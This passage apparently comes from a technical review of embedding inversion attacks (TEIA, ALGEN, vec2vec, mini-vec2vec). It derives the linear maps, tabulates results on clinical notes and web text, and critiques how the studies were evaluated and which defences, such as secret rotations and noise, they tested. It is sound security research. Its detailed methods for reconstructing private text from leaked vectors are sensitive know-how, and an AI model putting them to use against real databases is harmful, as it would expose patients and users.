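| Medical history | 65.4% | 17.5% |

The three published reconstructions are almost verbatim. In one, "59 year-old male with a history of cardiomyopathy" became "59 year-old male with a past of cardiomyopathy", and the rest of the sentence was unchanged, including a heart measurement of 45–50%. In the others, "altered mental status" became "different mental status" and "increasing dyspnea" became "worsening dyspnea". Computed over words, the Rouge-L of these three reconstructions is 0.88 to 0.94. TEIA averaged 0.18 on QNLI with the same target and external corpus and twice as many leaked pairs.

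The recovery rates are not based on a few chosen sentences, so selection cannot explain them, although authors naturally choose good examples and Huang's QNLI examples are also far better than the QNLI average. The formulaic style of clinical notes cannot fully explain the rates either. An inverter can learn that notes often begin with "this is a" and an age, but it still has to get the age from the embedding, and numbers are usually among the first things that inverters get wrong. For example, Vec2Text's first guess about the glass artist had the wrong birthday, and TEIA changed 2009 to 2011 in one of Huang's QNLI examples.

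One possible explanation is that the test included notes from the training set. Neither the paper nor the thesis describes a separate set of test notes. The errors also resemble the augmented data. The augmentation prompt specified five new versions of each sentence, with synonyms replacing at most two words, and each of the three reconstructions differs from its original by one or two such substitutions. The attacker has no real embeddings for the rewritten sentences, so the natural choice would be to pair them with the embedding of the original, although Huang does not specify this. An inverter trained that way could output a rewrite of a leaked note when given the embedding of the original.

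This evidence is not conclusive, because an inverter trained on synonym rewrites might also substitute synonyms in notes outside its training data, if it could decode their embeddings well enough. The direct attack's result is a stronger objection to the overlap explanation. That attack used the same leaked pairs, so it would also have trained on any test notes among them, yet it recovered only 7.8% of ages. Overlap would explain the whole difference only if TEIA memorised the notes much better, perhaps because it trained on several versions of each.

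Accidental overlap between the leaked and test notes is another possible explanation, because many hospital notes are near-copies of others. Gabriel, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and characterizing highly similar notes in big clinical note datasets*, found that 310,230 of about 2.07 million MIMIC-III notes, or 15%, had at least one near-duplicate. This is probably too few to explain the result. A random sample of 4,000 contains about one note in 500, and the average group of near-duplicates has fewer than three members, so a test note would rarely have a copy in the leaked set. The risk is higher if Huang and colleagues sampled from one type of note, or if several notes about the same patient begin with the same sentence. Gabriel and colleagues would have missed these shared sentences because they compared whole notes.

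The clinical result therefore does not show that TEIA can recover patients' ages from notes outside the leak. A convincing test would put all of each patient's notes in either the training set or the test set. The other experiments also have the problem that no test set is described, but their scores are too low to suggest that the inverter was reproducing memorised sentences.

### Later comparisons

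Later work has done little to establish how well TEIA performs. Raelijohn and colleagues repeat its published scores without rerunning it. Chen and colleagues regard 8,000 pairs as a large leak. They compare ALGEN, which needs far fewer pairs, with Vec2Text but not with TEIA.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) did run TEIA in *Zero2Text* as a baseline for their own method, and it failed. They gave it 1,000 pairs from general web text and tested it on 200 web search passages and 200 biomedical texts, with four target encoders. Its Rouge-L was between 5 and 7 out of 100, below both Vec2Text (8 to 9) and ALGEN (14 to 16). For example, for a passage about a communication protocol for building automation, it produced a sentence about a preview programme for high school students.

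This test was much harder than the original because the attacker had an eighth as many pairs, and they came from a different kind of text than the stolen embeddings. A similar mismatch also weakens attacks on hidden states. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* describes an attack that trains Llama-3 to imitate another language model and then uses the imitation to invert that model's hidden states. The attack worked less well when the attacker's training texts differed from the users' prompts.

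But a shortage of suitable pairs does not fully explain TEIA's failure. Kim and colleagues also compared the surrogate's vectors for biomedical texts with the real OpenAI embeddings. The average cosine similarity was about 0.005, roughly what two random directions would give, so the surrogate had learned essentially nothing that carried over to these texts. ALGEN's linear map, fitted to the same number of pairs from the same source, reached 0.28 to 0.32, so the pairs evidently contained usable information that TEIA's training did not extract.

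The implementation may partly explain TEIA's poor result. Kim and colleagues describe TEIA's adapter as a small neural network, while Huang's thesis calls it a linear transformation in one chapter and a small neural network in another. Kim and colleagues also mention no external corpus for the TEIA run, although ALGEN's inverter trained on 150,000 texts. In Huang and colleagues' tests, extra text alone produced at least half of the improvement. The experiment shows that TEIA performs poorly when the leak is small and unlike the stolen texts, but it did not repeat the original conditions, which included 8,000 well-matched pairs.

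## Fitting a linear map from a few leaked pairs

TEIA makes the attacker's encoder imitate the target, so the attacker has to train a new inverter for every target. ALGEN converts vectors in the opposite direction. The attacker trains one inverter on its own encoder, and a single matrix then converts stolen vectors into that encoder's space. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker trains the inverter, which requires no leaked data. Chen and colleagues used FLAN-T5-small, an open language model with an encoder half and a decoder half. The encoder half gives 512 numbers per text. They trained the decoder half on 150,000 English web texts to turn these vectors back into text, which took about three hours on one graphics processor.
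2. The attacker embeds the leaked texts with its own encoder and computes the matrix W that best converts the target's vectors for those texts into its own.
3. The attacker multiplies each stolen vector by W and passes the result to the inverter.

Only the matrix W depends on the target encoder, so an attacker who later steals vectors from a different encoder computes a new W and reuses the inverter.

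### Deriving the map

Suppose b pairs have leaked. Let E_V hold the target's vectors, one text per row with m numbers each, and let E_A hold the attacker's vectors for the same texts, with n numbers each. The attacker wants E_V W to be as close as possible to E_A. Least squares measures closeness by the total squared error:

minimize ‖E_A − E_V W‖²

At the minimum, no small change to W reduces the error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

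E_VᵀE_V W = E_VᵀE_A

and if the m × m matrix E_VᵀE_V has an inverse, the solution is

W = (E_VᵀE_V)⁻¹ E_VᵀE_A

This is ordinary linear regression. Each column of W predicts one attacker coordinate from all m target coordinates. Unlike the Procrustes solution, W can stretch as well as rotate, and it can map between spaces of different dimensions without padding.

In the earlier example of the flight, the train and the eggs, let Model 2 be the target and Model 1 the attacker's encoder, and suppose that only the flight and egg pairs have leaked. E_V then has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and E_A has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). E_VᵀE_V is the identity matrix, so W equals E_VᵀE_A, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). W converts the stolen vector for the train sentence, (0, 1), to (0.8, 0.6), which is the attacker's own vector for that sentence.

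The conversion is exact because these two models differ only by a rotation. Suppose instead that the attacker's encoder places the train sentence at (0.6, 0.8), and that all three pairs have leaked. Now no matrix fits all of them, and least squares finds a compromise, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.7, 0.7):

| Text | Target's vector | Converted vector | Attacker's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| My flight is delayed | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.92, 0.08) | (1, 0) |
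| My train is late | (0, 1) | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Add two eggs | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.06, −1.06) | (0, −1) |

The total squared error is 0.04, half of what the first matrix would give on the same three pairs.

### What a few pairs can determine

The matrix E_VᵀE_V has an inverse only if the leaked vectors span all m dimensions, which takes at least m pairs. Four of the six encoders that Chen and colleagues attacked produce 768 numbers per text. The other two, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-large, produce 1,536 and 3,072. The formula therefore fails for all six encoders with 500 pairs, and for the OpenAI encoders even with 1,000.

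Chen and colleagues report scores in these cases too, so their software presumably computed the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which is the name they give to (E_VᵀE_V)⁻¹E_Vᵀ. The two are the same only when the ordinary inverse exists. With fewer pairs than dimensions, infinitely many matrices fit the leaked pairs perfectly, and the pseudo-inverse selects the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. If none of the leaked vectors is a combination of the others, that matrix is

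W = E_Vᵀ(E_V E_Vᵀ)⁻¹ E_A

Multiplying a stolen vector e by this W gives

eW = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c_b a_b

where a₁, …, a_b are the attacker's vectors for the leaked texts and the weights c come from e E_Vᵀ(E_V E_Vᵀ)⁻¹. In other words, the method finds the mixture of leaked target vectors that comes closest to the stolen vector, then mixes the attacker's vectors for the same texts in the same proportions. It discards any part of the stolen vector that lies outside the span of the leaked ones.

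With a single pair, the sum has one term:

eW = (e · v₁ / ‖v₁‖²) a₁

where v₁ is the target's vector for the leaked text. Every stolen vector becomes a multiple of a₁. If only the flight pair has leaked in the original example, W converts the train vector to (0.8, 0) and the egg vector to (0, 0). The train sentence now points in exactly the same direction as the flight sentence, and the egg sentence has no direction at all.

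This conflicts with the claim by Chen and colleagues that one leaked pair is enough for partial success. They base that claim on a Rouge-L score slightly above the one for random vectors. But the direction of the converted vector contains no information about the stolen text, and judging by their scores, its length makes no difference. With one pair, the attack scored 9.27 on both mT5 and ada-002, two very different encoders, and the score stayed at 9.27 when they rescaled W by factors of up to 11. The simplest explanation is that the inverter produced the same sentence for all 200 test texts. The score would then measure how much that sentence resembles 200 others from the same web collection. It probably exceeds the random-vector score because a₁ is a real text's vector, which leads the inverter to produce a typical sentence. The attacker learns only how similar the stolen text's vector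 is to the leaked one, and can compute that without an inverter.

The rescaling came from a test of regularisation, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it:

W = (E_VᵀE_V + λI)⁻¹ E_VᵀE_A

This inverse exists for any number of pairs. *LAGO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which extends ALGEN to several languages, includes the same term to stabilise the calculation when pairs are scarce. The term doesn't remove the underlying limit, because the formula equals E_Vᵀ(E_V E_Vᵀ + λI)⁻¹E_A, so the converted vectors are still mixtures of the same b vectors.

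In Chen and colleagues' tests, values of λ up to 0.1 changed Rouge-L by about one point, which is within the noise for 200 texts. A λ of 10 reduced the score at 1,000 pairs from 43 to 26 for mT5 and from 41 to 22 for ada-002. If the vectors have length one, the diagonal entries of E_VᵀE_V sum to 1,000, an average of about 1.3 per dimension for mT5. A λ of 10 is small compared with the entry for a direction that all texts share, but much larger than the entries for the directions that distinguish them. Strong regularisation therefore shrinks the differences between texts while preserving what they have in common.

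Without regularisation, the score rises steadily with the number of pairs:

| Leaked pairs | 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5 | 9.3 | 18.4 | 20.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 43.4 |
| ada-002 | 9.3 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 23.8 | 37.7 | 41.5 |

The derivation would predict roughly this pattern. Each new pair adds a direction, and the converted vectors cannot span the attacker's 512-dimensional space until at least 512 pairs have leaked. After that, more pairs only make the fit more accurate. In a separate test on the four 768-dimensional encoders, Chen and colleagues found that results improved sharply up to 1,000 pairs but little between 2,000 and 8,000. They also found that with up to 100 pairs, W converted the leaked texts' own vectors perfectly. As with TEIA's adapter, a perfect fit to so few pairs is not evidence that W will work on stolen texts.

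### English results with 1,000 pairs

Chen and colleagues ran their main test on web text from MultiHPLT, which also supplied the inverter's training data. They then attacked English search passages from mMARCO, once with an inverter trained on other search passages and once with the inverter trained on web text. The scores are Rouge-L out of 100.

| Target encoder | Web text | Search passages | Search passages, inverter trained on web text |
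|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 45.8 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| GTR | 38.3 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| mT5 | 43.4 | 25.5 | 19.3 |
| mBERT | 39.9 | 21.3 | 17.2 |
| ada-002 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 19.1 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 41.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Attacker's own encoder (no conversion) | 54.2 | 54.5 | not tested |

On web text, ALGEN scores between 38 and 46, far above the random-vector baseline of 7. It scores highest on T5, perhaps because the attacker's FLAN-T5 belongs to the same family. T5, mT5 and mBERT are general language models, but companies are more likely to store vectors from encoders built for search, such as GTR and the two OpenAI models, on which ALGEN scores 38 to 41.

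Vec2Text's score of under 20 comes from the same web text and the same 1,000 pairs. The comparison is fair for an attacker who has only a small leak, but it reveals little about the two methods in general, because only ALGEN's inverter had also learned from other texts. A method such as TEIA, which also uses outside text, would be a closer comparison, but Chen and colleagues did not include one.

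They suggest that the inverter is the main bottleneck, since it reaches only 54 even on the attacker's own vectors. The web results are consistent with this, because conversion lowers the score by only 8 to 16 points. On the search passages, the inverter also reaches 54 on the attacker's own vectors, but conversion lowers the score by 25 to 35 points, so most of the loss there comes from the map.

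An earlier experiment supports this second reading. *Squeezing More Out of Vec2Text with Embedding Space Alignment* (Ben-Tov, 2024) fitted one linear layer to convert E5 vectors into GTR vectors, then passed the results to a Vec2Text model already trained on GTR. The layer was trained on 5.33 million passages, so pairs were not scarce. On GTR's own vectors, Vec2Text recovered 20.6% of texts exactly, with a token F1 (a score for shared tokens) of 92.5%. On converted E5 vectors, it recovered none exactly and token F1 was 29.3%, compared with 9.9% without conversion. The output usually kept the text's subject: a sentence about the Oregon Desert Trail as a network of trails and dirt roads became one about a "two-track road and travel network" in the desert. Vec2Text may be especially sensitive to conversion errors, because its corrector revises the text to match the converted vector, which is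 itself slightly wrong.

The cosine between converted vectors and the attacker's own vectors barely reflects these losses. For ada-002 with the web-trained inverter, the cosine falls only from 0.93 on web text to 0.91 on search passages, while Rouge-L falls from 41 to 19. Chen and colleagues report cosines consistently above 0.8, even with few pairs. With one pair, all converted vectors lie along the same line, so a cosine above 0.8 would mean that the attacker's encoder gives almost any two texts similar directions, as E5 does. The right baseline would then be the average cosine between the attacker's vectors for unrelated texts.

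Conversion may hurt reconstruction less on web text because much of that text is boilerplate. In one published example, the inverter reproduced an advertisement for flights from Hermosillo in Mexico almost word for word, but replaced Hermosillo with Las Vegas. It also got the file name wrong in a stock sentence about Windows system files, and turned "KOffice Project Reviews" into "DevOps Project Reviews". The inverter had trained on 150,000 texts from the same collection and had probably learned many such templates. An approximate vector is enough to select the right template, but not to fill in the right name. Templates do not explain every success, since in another example the inverter got a limit of four million dollars right even though its sentence was worded quite differently from the original.

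BLEU-2 scores, which count single words and pairs of adjacent words, fit the same explanation. They are 26 to 34 on web text but only 2 to 6 when the web-trained inverter attacks search passages. The reconstructions still contain many of the right words (BLEU-1 is 22 to 31) but seldom in the right order. The leaked pairs in that test apparently still came from search passages, an advantage that Kim and colleagues consider unrealistic.

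Chen and colleagues also measured how well the attack recovers names and numbers from web text. They used F1, which combines the share of the original's details that reappear with the share of the reconstruction's details that are correct. The overall score was 20 to 24 out of 100, depending on the encoder. Products scored 49 to 55, organisations 28 to 34, cities and countries 11 to 22, and dates 11 to 15. The score for products may also depend on templates, since the only product marked in the published examples is Windows. The test has no random-vector baseline, so some of the matches may be due to chance. An attacker looking for a particular person's travel dates would care more about the low scores for places and dates than about a Rouge-L of 41.

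An imprecise map may be good enough if the attacker only has to choose among candidates. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same least-squares map to convert image embeddings, matched the converted vectors to descriptive tags, and had language models write captions from the tags.

### Secretly transformed vectors

A company might try to protect its database by applying a secret transformation to every vector before storing it. If the transformation is a rotation or a fixed shuffle of the coordinates, dot products stay the same and search still works, but an inverter trained on the original encoder no longer works. This is a good test of transfer because the stored vectors contain the same information as the originals and differ from them only by a linear map.

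ALGEN needs no modification to handle it. Suppose the company multiplies each vector by a secret invertible matrix T, so that the leaked vectors are the rows of E_V T. With enough pairs, the formula gives

W′ = (TᵀE_VᵀE_V T)⁻¹ TᵀE_VᵀE_A = T⁻¹W

and a stolen vector eT becomes eTT⁻¹W = eW, exactly as it would without the defence. The attacker does not have to compute T, or even know that it exists. In the two-dimensional example, swapping the target's two coordinates merely swaps the two rows of W. With fewer pairs than dimensions, the cancellation is still exact for rotations and shuffles, though not for every T.

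Chen and colleagues tested two such defences on SNLI, a collection of short English sentences. The defences were a fixed shuffle and a linear transformation from WET, an embedding watermarking scheme that also rescales each transformed vector to length one. Random vectors score a Rouge-L of 12.4 on these texts, higher than on web text.

| Target encoder | No defence | Linear transformation | Shuffle |
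|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 35.3 |
| GTR | 37.4 | 35.6 | 31.0 |
| mT5 | 38.0 | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| mBERT | 35.5 | 34.4 | 30.3 |
| ada-002 | 38.2 | 31.7 | 33.9 |

Every score remained far above 12.4, and the attack kept at least about three-quarters of its margin over random vectors. The linear transformation also made the embeddings less useful to their owner. For ada-002, the accuracy of a classifier trained on them fell from 74.5% to 64.5%.

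Algebraically, a fixed shuffle should not affect the attack, and the cosines between converted and correct vectors changed by less than 0.002. Yet Rouge-L fell by 4 to 8 points for every encoder. If the inverter received the same vectors, the drop must have another cause, such as a different sample of texts or a different training run, and so is not evidence that shuffling offers partial protection.

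Noise is harder to defeat because it differs from vector to vector, so no fixed matrix can undo it. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each coordinate reduced the score for ada-002 from 38 to 21, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy from 74.5% to 49.5%. Chen and colleagues also tried two noise mechanisms based on local differential privacy, which formally limits how much a released vector reveals about its text. These brought Rouge-L on SNLI to between 10.9 and 13.4. Random vectors give 29% to 35% of the attack's original score, so on these figures the noise stopped the attack completely. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the defence is inadequate, because the attack keeps more than 25% of its original score. On film reviews, the noise apparently stopped the attack without reducing classification accuracy for ada-002, a surprisingly good result that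 needs confirmation.

A secret transformation protects the vectors from an attacker whose pairs come only from the original encoder. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), a study of embeddings that databases mark as deleted but do not erase, Vec2Text scored a Rouge-L of 7.3 out of 100 on 500 randomly rotated embeddings. With the rotation reversed, it scored 21.5, about the same as on unrotated embeddings. The attacker in that study reads the secret matrix from the server's configuration files, but an attacker with leaked pairs from the transformed database would not need those files. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) considers a curious user who has such pairs. It notes that enough independent pairs reveal a secret rotation through the Procrustes solution, a form of what cryptographers call a known-plaintext attack.

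The attacker may not need as many pairs as dimensions. *SHARD* (2026) tested an attacker who had rotated vectors, the original encoder (E5-small) and a list of 100,500 candidate paragraphs. With 50 known pairs, the attacker ranked the correct paragraph first 53.5% of the time and in the top ten 78.4% of the time. Fifty pairs determine the rotation in at most 50 directions, which would give an inverter an imprecise vector, but they are often enough to identify the stolen paragraph if it is on the list.

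The same weakness could affect secret rotations of hidden states. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) adapt a language model so that a server can run it on vectors the user has secretly rotated. With the rotation, the server's ten best guesses included the correct token at most 1.3% of the time, down from over 35%. Yukhimchuk and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks than those they tested may be possible if the user reuses the rotation or the server learns some of the texts. The server receives one vector per token, so a single known document could supply hundreds of pairs.

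## Translating vectors without matching pairs

An attacker with leaked pairs can find the map between two spaces by regression. Jha and colleagues showed that an attacker with only vectors can often convert them too. The attacker embeds its own texts with a familiar encoder. It then has two large collections of vectors with no texts in common, and looks for a function that makes one collection fit the other. With the right function, the attacker can use any tool built for the familiar encoder, including an inverter, on the converted vectors.

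The search uses the relative positions of groups of texts. If both collections contain recipes, film reviews and legal notices, these groups should form roughly the same pattern in both spaces, and the attacker looks for the rotation that aligns the two patterns. The search has a single answer only if the pattern is irregular. Three equally similar groups would form an equilateral triangle, which fits onto itself in six ways, so the attacker would be left with six candidate maps.

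### vec2vec

The translator of Jha and colleagues, vec2vec, is a set of small neural networks that train together. Let x be a stolen vector, from space 1, and y a vector from the familiar encoder, in space 2. A vector passes through three networks:

1. An input adapter, A₁ for space 1 or A₂ for space 2, converts the vector to a common size.
2. A shared backbone T, the same for both spaces, turns the result into a latent vector. Ideally, a text's latent vector is the same whichever encoder it came from.
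3. An output adapter, B₁ or B₂, converts the latent vector into a vector in space 1 or space 2.

Going in through one space and out through the other gives a translation F. Going in and out through the same space gives a reconstruction R:

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))), F₂(y) = B₁(T(A₂(y)))

R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x))), R₂(y) = B₂(T(A₂(y)))

Jha and colleagues have no pairs showing which x belongs with which y, so they train the translator against four discriminators similar to the one in TEIA. Two are trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, one in each space. The other two do the same for the latent vectors, which pushes the two encoders' latents to look alike. As with TEIA, fooling the discriminators does not ensure that each text gets the right vector, so the training uses three more losses.

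The reconstruction loss penalises the networks for losing information on the way through the latent space:

L_rec = E‖R₁(x) − x‖² + E‖R₂(y) − y‖²

The cycle-consistency loss requires a vector to return to its starting point after a translation in each direction:

L_CC = E‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + E‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖²

The cycle loss stops the translator from mapping different texts to the same point, but does not guarantee that each text maps to the right point. For example, a translator that swaps the vectors for recipes and lawsuits in one direction and swaps them back in the other has a cycle loss of zero.

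The third loss, vector space preservation, requires translation to keep the similarities between texts. For a batch of stolen vectors, it is the average over all pairs i, j of

(xᵢ · xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ) · F₁(xⱼ))²

plus the same term for F₂. If recipes resemble film reviews more than lawsuits do, swapping recipes with lawsuits changes these dot products and raises the loss. TEIA's L_inter has the same purpose but needs leaked pairs, while this loss compares stolen vectors only with their own translations. The formula printed by Jha and colleagues instead compares dot products from two unrelated batches of texts. That is probably a misprint, because it would reward a translator for making all texts about equally similar.

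Jha and colleagues report that every component of their method is necessary, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Translating from GTE to GTR, the full method matched 91% of texts correctly, and each of five reduced versions matched none. Each reduced version was probably trained only once, since they list 25 full training runs in their account of computing time, exactly the number of settings they report. In a separate test on an unrelated pair of encoders, only three of 15 runs of the full method succeeded within a fixed training budget. At that rate, five runs in a row would fail by chance about a third of the time.

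### mini-vec2vec

Dar suspected that the map is close to a rotation and could be found without adversarial training. His method, mini-vec2vec, starts by clustering. Suppose that the attacker's own texts form three clusters, about travel, cooking and law. The cosine between the centres is 0.5 for travel and cooking, 0.2 for travel and law, and −0.1 for cooking and law. The stolen vectors form clusters P, Q and R, with cosines of 0.2 for P and Q, 0.5 for Q and R, and −0.1 for P and R. These cosines match only if Q is travel, R is cooking and P is law, so the attacker learns the topic of each stolen cluster without decoding any vectors.

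The full procedure has five steps:

1. Subtract each space's average vector and scale all vectors to length one.
2. Divide each space into 20 clusters and match the centres by their mutual cosines, as in the example.
3. Repeat step 2 on new clusterings, 30 times in all, and describe every vector by its cosines to the resulting 600 centres. These are relative representations, with matched cluster centres as anchors in place of leaked texts.
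4. For each stolen vector, find the 50 familiar vectors with the most similar descriptions and average them. Treat the stolen vector and this average as a pair, and fit a rotation to all such pairs with the Procrustes solution.
5. Refine the rotation. Rotate a sample of 10,000 stolen vectors, pair each with the average of its 50 nearest familiar vectors, fit a new rotation and average it with the old one. After 50 to 100 rounds, make one last correction using 500 clusters.

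The matching in step 2 is a quadratic assignment problem. If S¹ and S² hold the cosines between the centres in each space, the goal is to find the assignment π that maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ S¹ᵢⱼ S²_π(i)π(j)

With 20 clusters there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, too many to check one by one. Dar's program starts from one assignment and makes local changes until none improves it. It does this 30 times and keeps the best result. Some matchings will still be wrong, so step 3 combines 30 matchings. Step 4 averages 50 neighbours because no familiar vector belongs to exactly the same text as a stolen one.

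mini-vec2vec takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for most vec2vec translators. Dar used 60,000 texts and set 8,192 aside for testing, which left about 26,000 vectors per space. Jha and colleagues normally used a million per space.

Every step of mini-vec2vec depends only on distances and angles within each space, so secretly rotating the stored vectors should not affect it. The rotations discussed in the previous section would then fail even against an attacker who has no matching pairs, if the stolen database is large enough.

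### Matching translated texts

Jha and colleagues tested their method on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia passages, and so did Dar. Both trained their translators on stolen vectors from some texts and the attacker's own vectors from others, then translated the vectors of new texts. The table gives the top-1 accuracy among 8,192 target vectors for six of the 20 combinations. Granite is a multilingual encoder from IBM. The last column shows the accuracy of the vec2vec translators trained on Natural Questions when applied to hospital records from MIMIC.

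| Source → target | No translation | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec | vec2vec, hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Stella → GTR | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| GTR → GTE | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| GTR → E5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| E5 → GTR | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| GTE → E5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Over all 20 combinations, vec2vec scored 0.82 to 1.00 and mini-vec2vec 0.96 to 1.00. Six of these combinations pair related encoders, such as GTE and E5, which inflates the ranges slightly because such pairs hardly need translation. On hospital records, GTE vectors matched their E5 counterparts 98% of the time without translation and 54% of the time with it.

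For unrelated encoders, accuracy on hospital records ranged from 0.01 to 0.60. Even at the low end, the translation preserved some information. From GTR to E5, the correct record ranked about 1,400th on average out of 8,192, compared with about 4,096th by chance. Accuracy on tweets was much higher, at 0.53 to 1.00, but there were only 800 candidates.

vec2vec also coped with a much larger encoder. Between GTE and a four-billion-parameter Qwen encoder, it matched 92% of texts in one direction and 88% in the other, among 1,024 candidates, after 20 days of training. It did worse with CLIP, which embeds both images and text. Accuracy was at most 0.35 into CLIP's space and 0.72 out of it, and close to zero in both directions when the other encoder was GTE or E5.

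Jha and colleagues tested how many stolen vectors the method needs by training GTE-to-GTR translators on fewer GTE vectors, which stand for the stolen ones, while keeping all one million GTR vectors. This setup is realistic because an attacker can embed as many texts as they like with their own encoder. Accuracy was 0.92 with 500,000 stolen vectors, 0.81 with 50,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. Dar's results suggest that 26,000 can be enough for a linear method. Fifty thousand passages of 64 tokens are about 3.2 million tokens, or a few thousand documents of ordinary length, so a medium-sized company's database could be large enough.

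### Why a high cosine can mean nothing

Jha and colleagues compared vec2vec with optimal transport, a family of methods that match the items in two collections with the least total mismatch. They gave these methods an advantage by using two collections that held embeddings of the same texts, in unknown order. When translating from GTR to GTE, the best of these methods produced vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct ones, but its top-1 accuracy was 0.00. vec2vec had a similar cosine similarity, 0.87, and a top-1 accuracy of 0.93.

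The baseline's cosine depended almost entirely on the target encoder. For unrelated encoders, it was 0.85 into GTE, 0.83 into E5, 0.70 into GTR and 0.67 into Stella, regardless of the source. This is probably because the method converts each vector to a weighted average of target vectors. If it cannot identify the right targets, every text gets roughly the average vector of the target space, which is close to all the other vectors in GTE's and E5's spaces.

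A rough calculation shows how little room this leaves for information about the text. Let m be the length of the average vector in a space where all vectors have length one, and let c be the cosine between the translated and correct vectors after subtracting the average from both. The ordinary cosine is then about

m² + (1 − m²)c

A translator that always returns the average vector gets a cosine of m, so from the baseline's score, m is about 0.85 for GTE. Dar measured c directly as 0.51 for GTR to GTE, and the formula then gives a cosine of 0.86. A method that matches 98% of texts and one that matches none would therefore differ by about 0.01 in cosine.

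Dar's figure also shows why good matching need not lead to good reconstruction. A cosine of 0.51 is an angle of 59 degrees, which is close enough to pick out the right text because unrelated texts lie at around 90 degrees in a 768-dimensional space. But an inverter has to reconstruct the text from the vector itself, and once the average is removed, the remaining vector points well away from the correct direction.

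### Unstable runs and a replication

Jha and colleagues report the best of several training runs, because adversarial training is sensitive to its random starting point. Of the 15 translators they trained between related encoders, 14 reached 80% accuracy within the training budget, compared with three between unrelated encoders. They do not explain how they identified the best run. If they used top-1 accuracy, an attacker could not choose a run this way, because measuring it requires matching pairs.

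Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, reran vec2vec and mini-vec2vec on ten encoder combinations, with 250,000 Natural Questions passages per side, and averaged over five runs instead of choosing the best. They measured the share of candidates that lie closer to the translated vector than the correct one does, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. vec2vec averaged 0.41, scoring at or near chance on five combinations and 0.14 on its best. mini-vec2vec averaged 0.0003.

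After vec2vec translated vectors from Stella to GTE, the right text ranked about 1,143rd on average, even though these vectors match perfectly without translation. Chance selection of runs does not fully explain vec2vec's poor results, because Jha and colleagues found training between related encoders to be fairly reliable. The smaller training set is one possible cause, though their tests suggest it should have been large enough. Differences in settings or training time are another possible cause, since they found that vec2vec fails without careful tuning.

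mini-vec2vec has a weak spot too. Dar found that it sometimes settled on a worse solution for GTR and GTE, with about 90% accuracy, and used 30 clusters instead of 20 for that pair. In the rerun by Schnaus and colleagues, the right text ranked about 21st on average from GTR to GTE, with large differences between runs. Their own method, GeoWarP, keeps the clustering but uses a better solver for the assignment problem and pairs vectors one to one. On the same combination, the average rank was 1.1. Their tests of individual components point to the solver as the most important change.

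It is unclear whether an attacker can recognise a good run without pairs. Schnaus and colleagues say that no signal is available for this. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, are more hopeful about a different method, which rotates one collection until its dense regions overlap those of the other. They restarted it 50 times and kept the rotation with the most overlap, which was a good one on simple data. With a method that needs as little compute as mini-vec2vec, an attacker could also run it many times and check whether the maps agree. Agreement would be encouraging but wouldn't prove the maps are right, because several runs can make the same mistake.

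### From translated vectors to information

An attacker can extract some information without an inverter. In attribute inference, the attacker embeds a list of labels with the familiar encoder and finds the labels closest to each translated vector. Jha and colleagues tried this on tweets, with 19 topics and one guess per tweet, and on hospital records, with 2,673 disease descriptions and ten guesses per record. An attempt counted as a success if at least one guessed label was right. The table compares translated vectors with untranslated ones and with an ideal case, in which the same encoder embeds both texts and labels.

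| Texts and encoders | Translated | Untranslated | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, unrelated encoders | 0.24–0.37 | 0.04–0.22 | 0.24–0.34 |
| Tweets, related encoders | 0.26–0.38 | 0.16–0.36 | 0.28–0.34 |
| Hospital records, unrelated encoders | 0.09–0.36 | 0.03–0.20 | 0.76–1.00 |
| Hospital records, related encoders | 0.36–0.90 | 0.40–0.98 | 0.96–1.00 |

For tweets, translated vectors perform almost as well as the ideal case, but the ideal case is poor, with the closest topic correct only about a third of the time. For hospital records, the ideal case is very good, but translation loses most of that performance. Between unrelated encoders, translated vectors usually score higher than untranslated ones, with the largest gap from Granite to GTE (0.36 against 0.13). They do no better than untranslated vectors when the translation is from Granite or GTR into E5. Between related encoders,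 translation lowers the score for hospital records every time.

The untranslated scores are a weak baseline for diseases. An attack succeeds if one of its ten guessed labels is correct, and a record may mention many conditions, so an attacker who always guessed the ten most common conditions might do well without any vectors. Jha and colleagues do not report that score, but they point out that disease names such as "alveolar periostitis" never appear in the translator's training data, which suggests that the translator captures more than the topics it was trained on.

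ZSInvert, an inverter that searches for a text by repeatedly querying an encoder, then reconstructed text from the translated vectors. After translation, it can query the attacker's own encoder, so the attacker still needs no access to the target encoder. GPT-4o judged whether each output leaked any information about the original text. For the best combinations of encoders, it found leaks for 80% of 50 emails from Enron, the defunct energy company, and 67% of 50 tweets.

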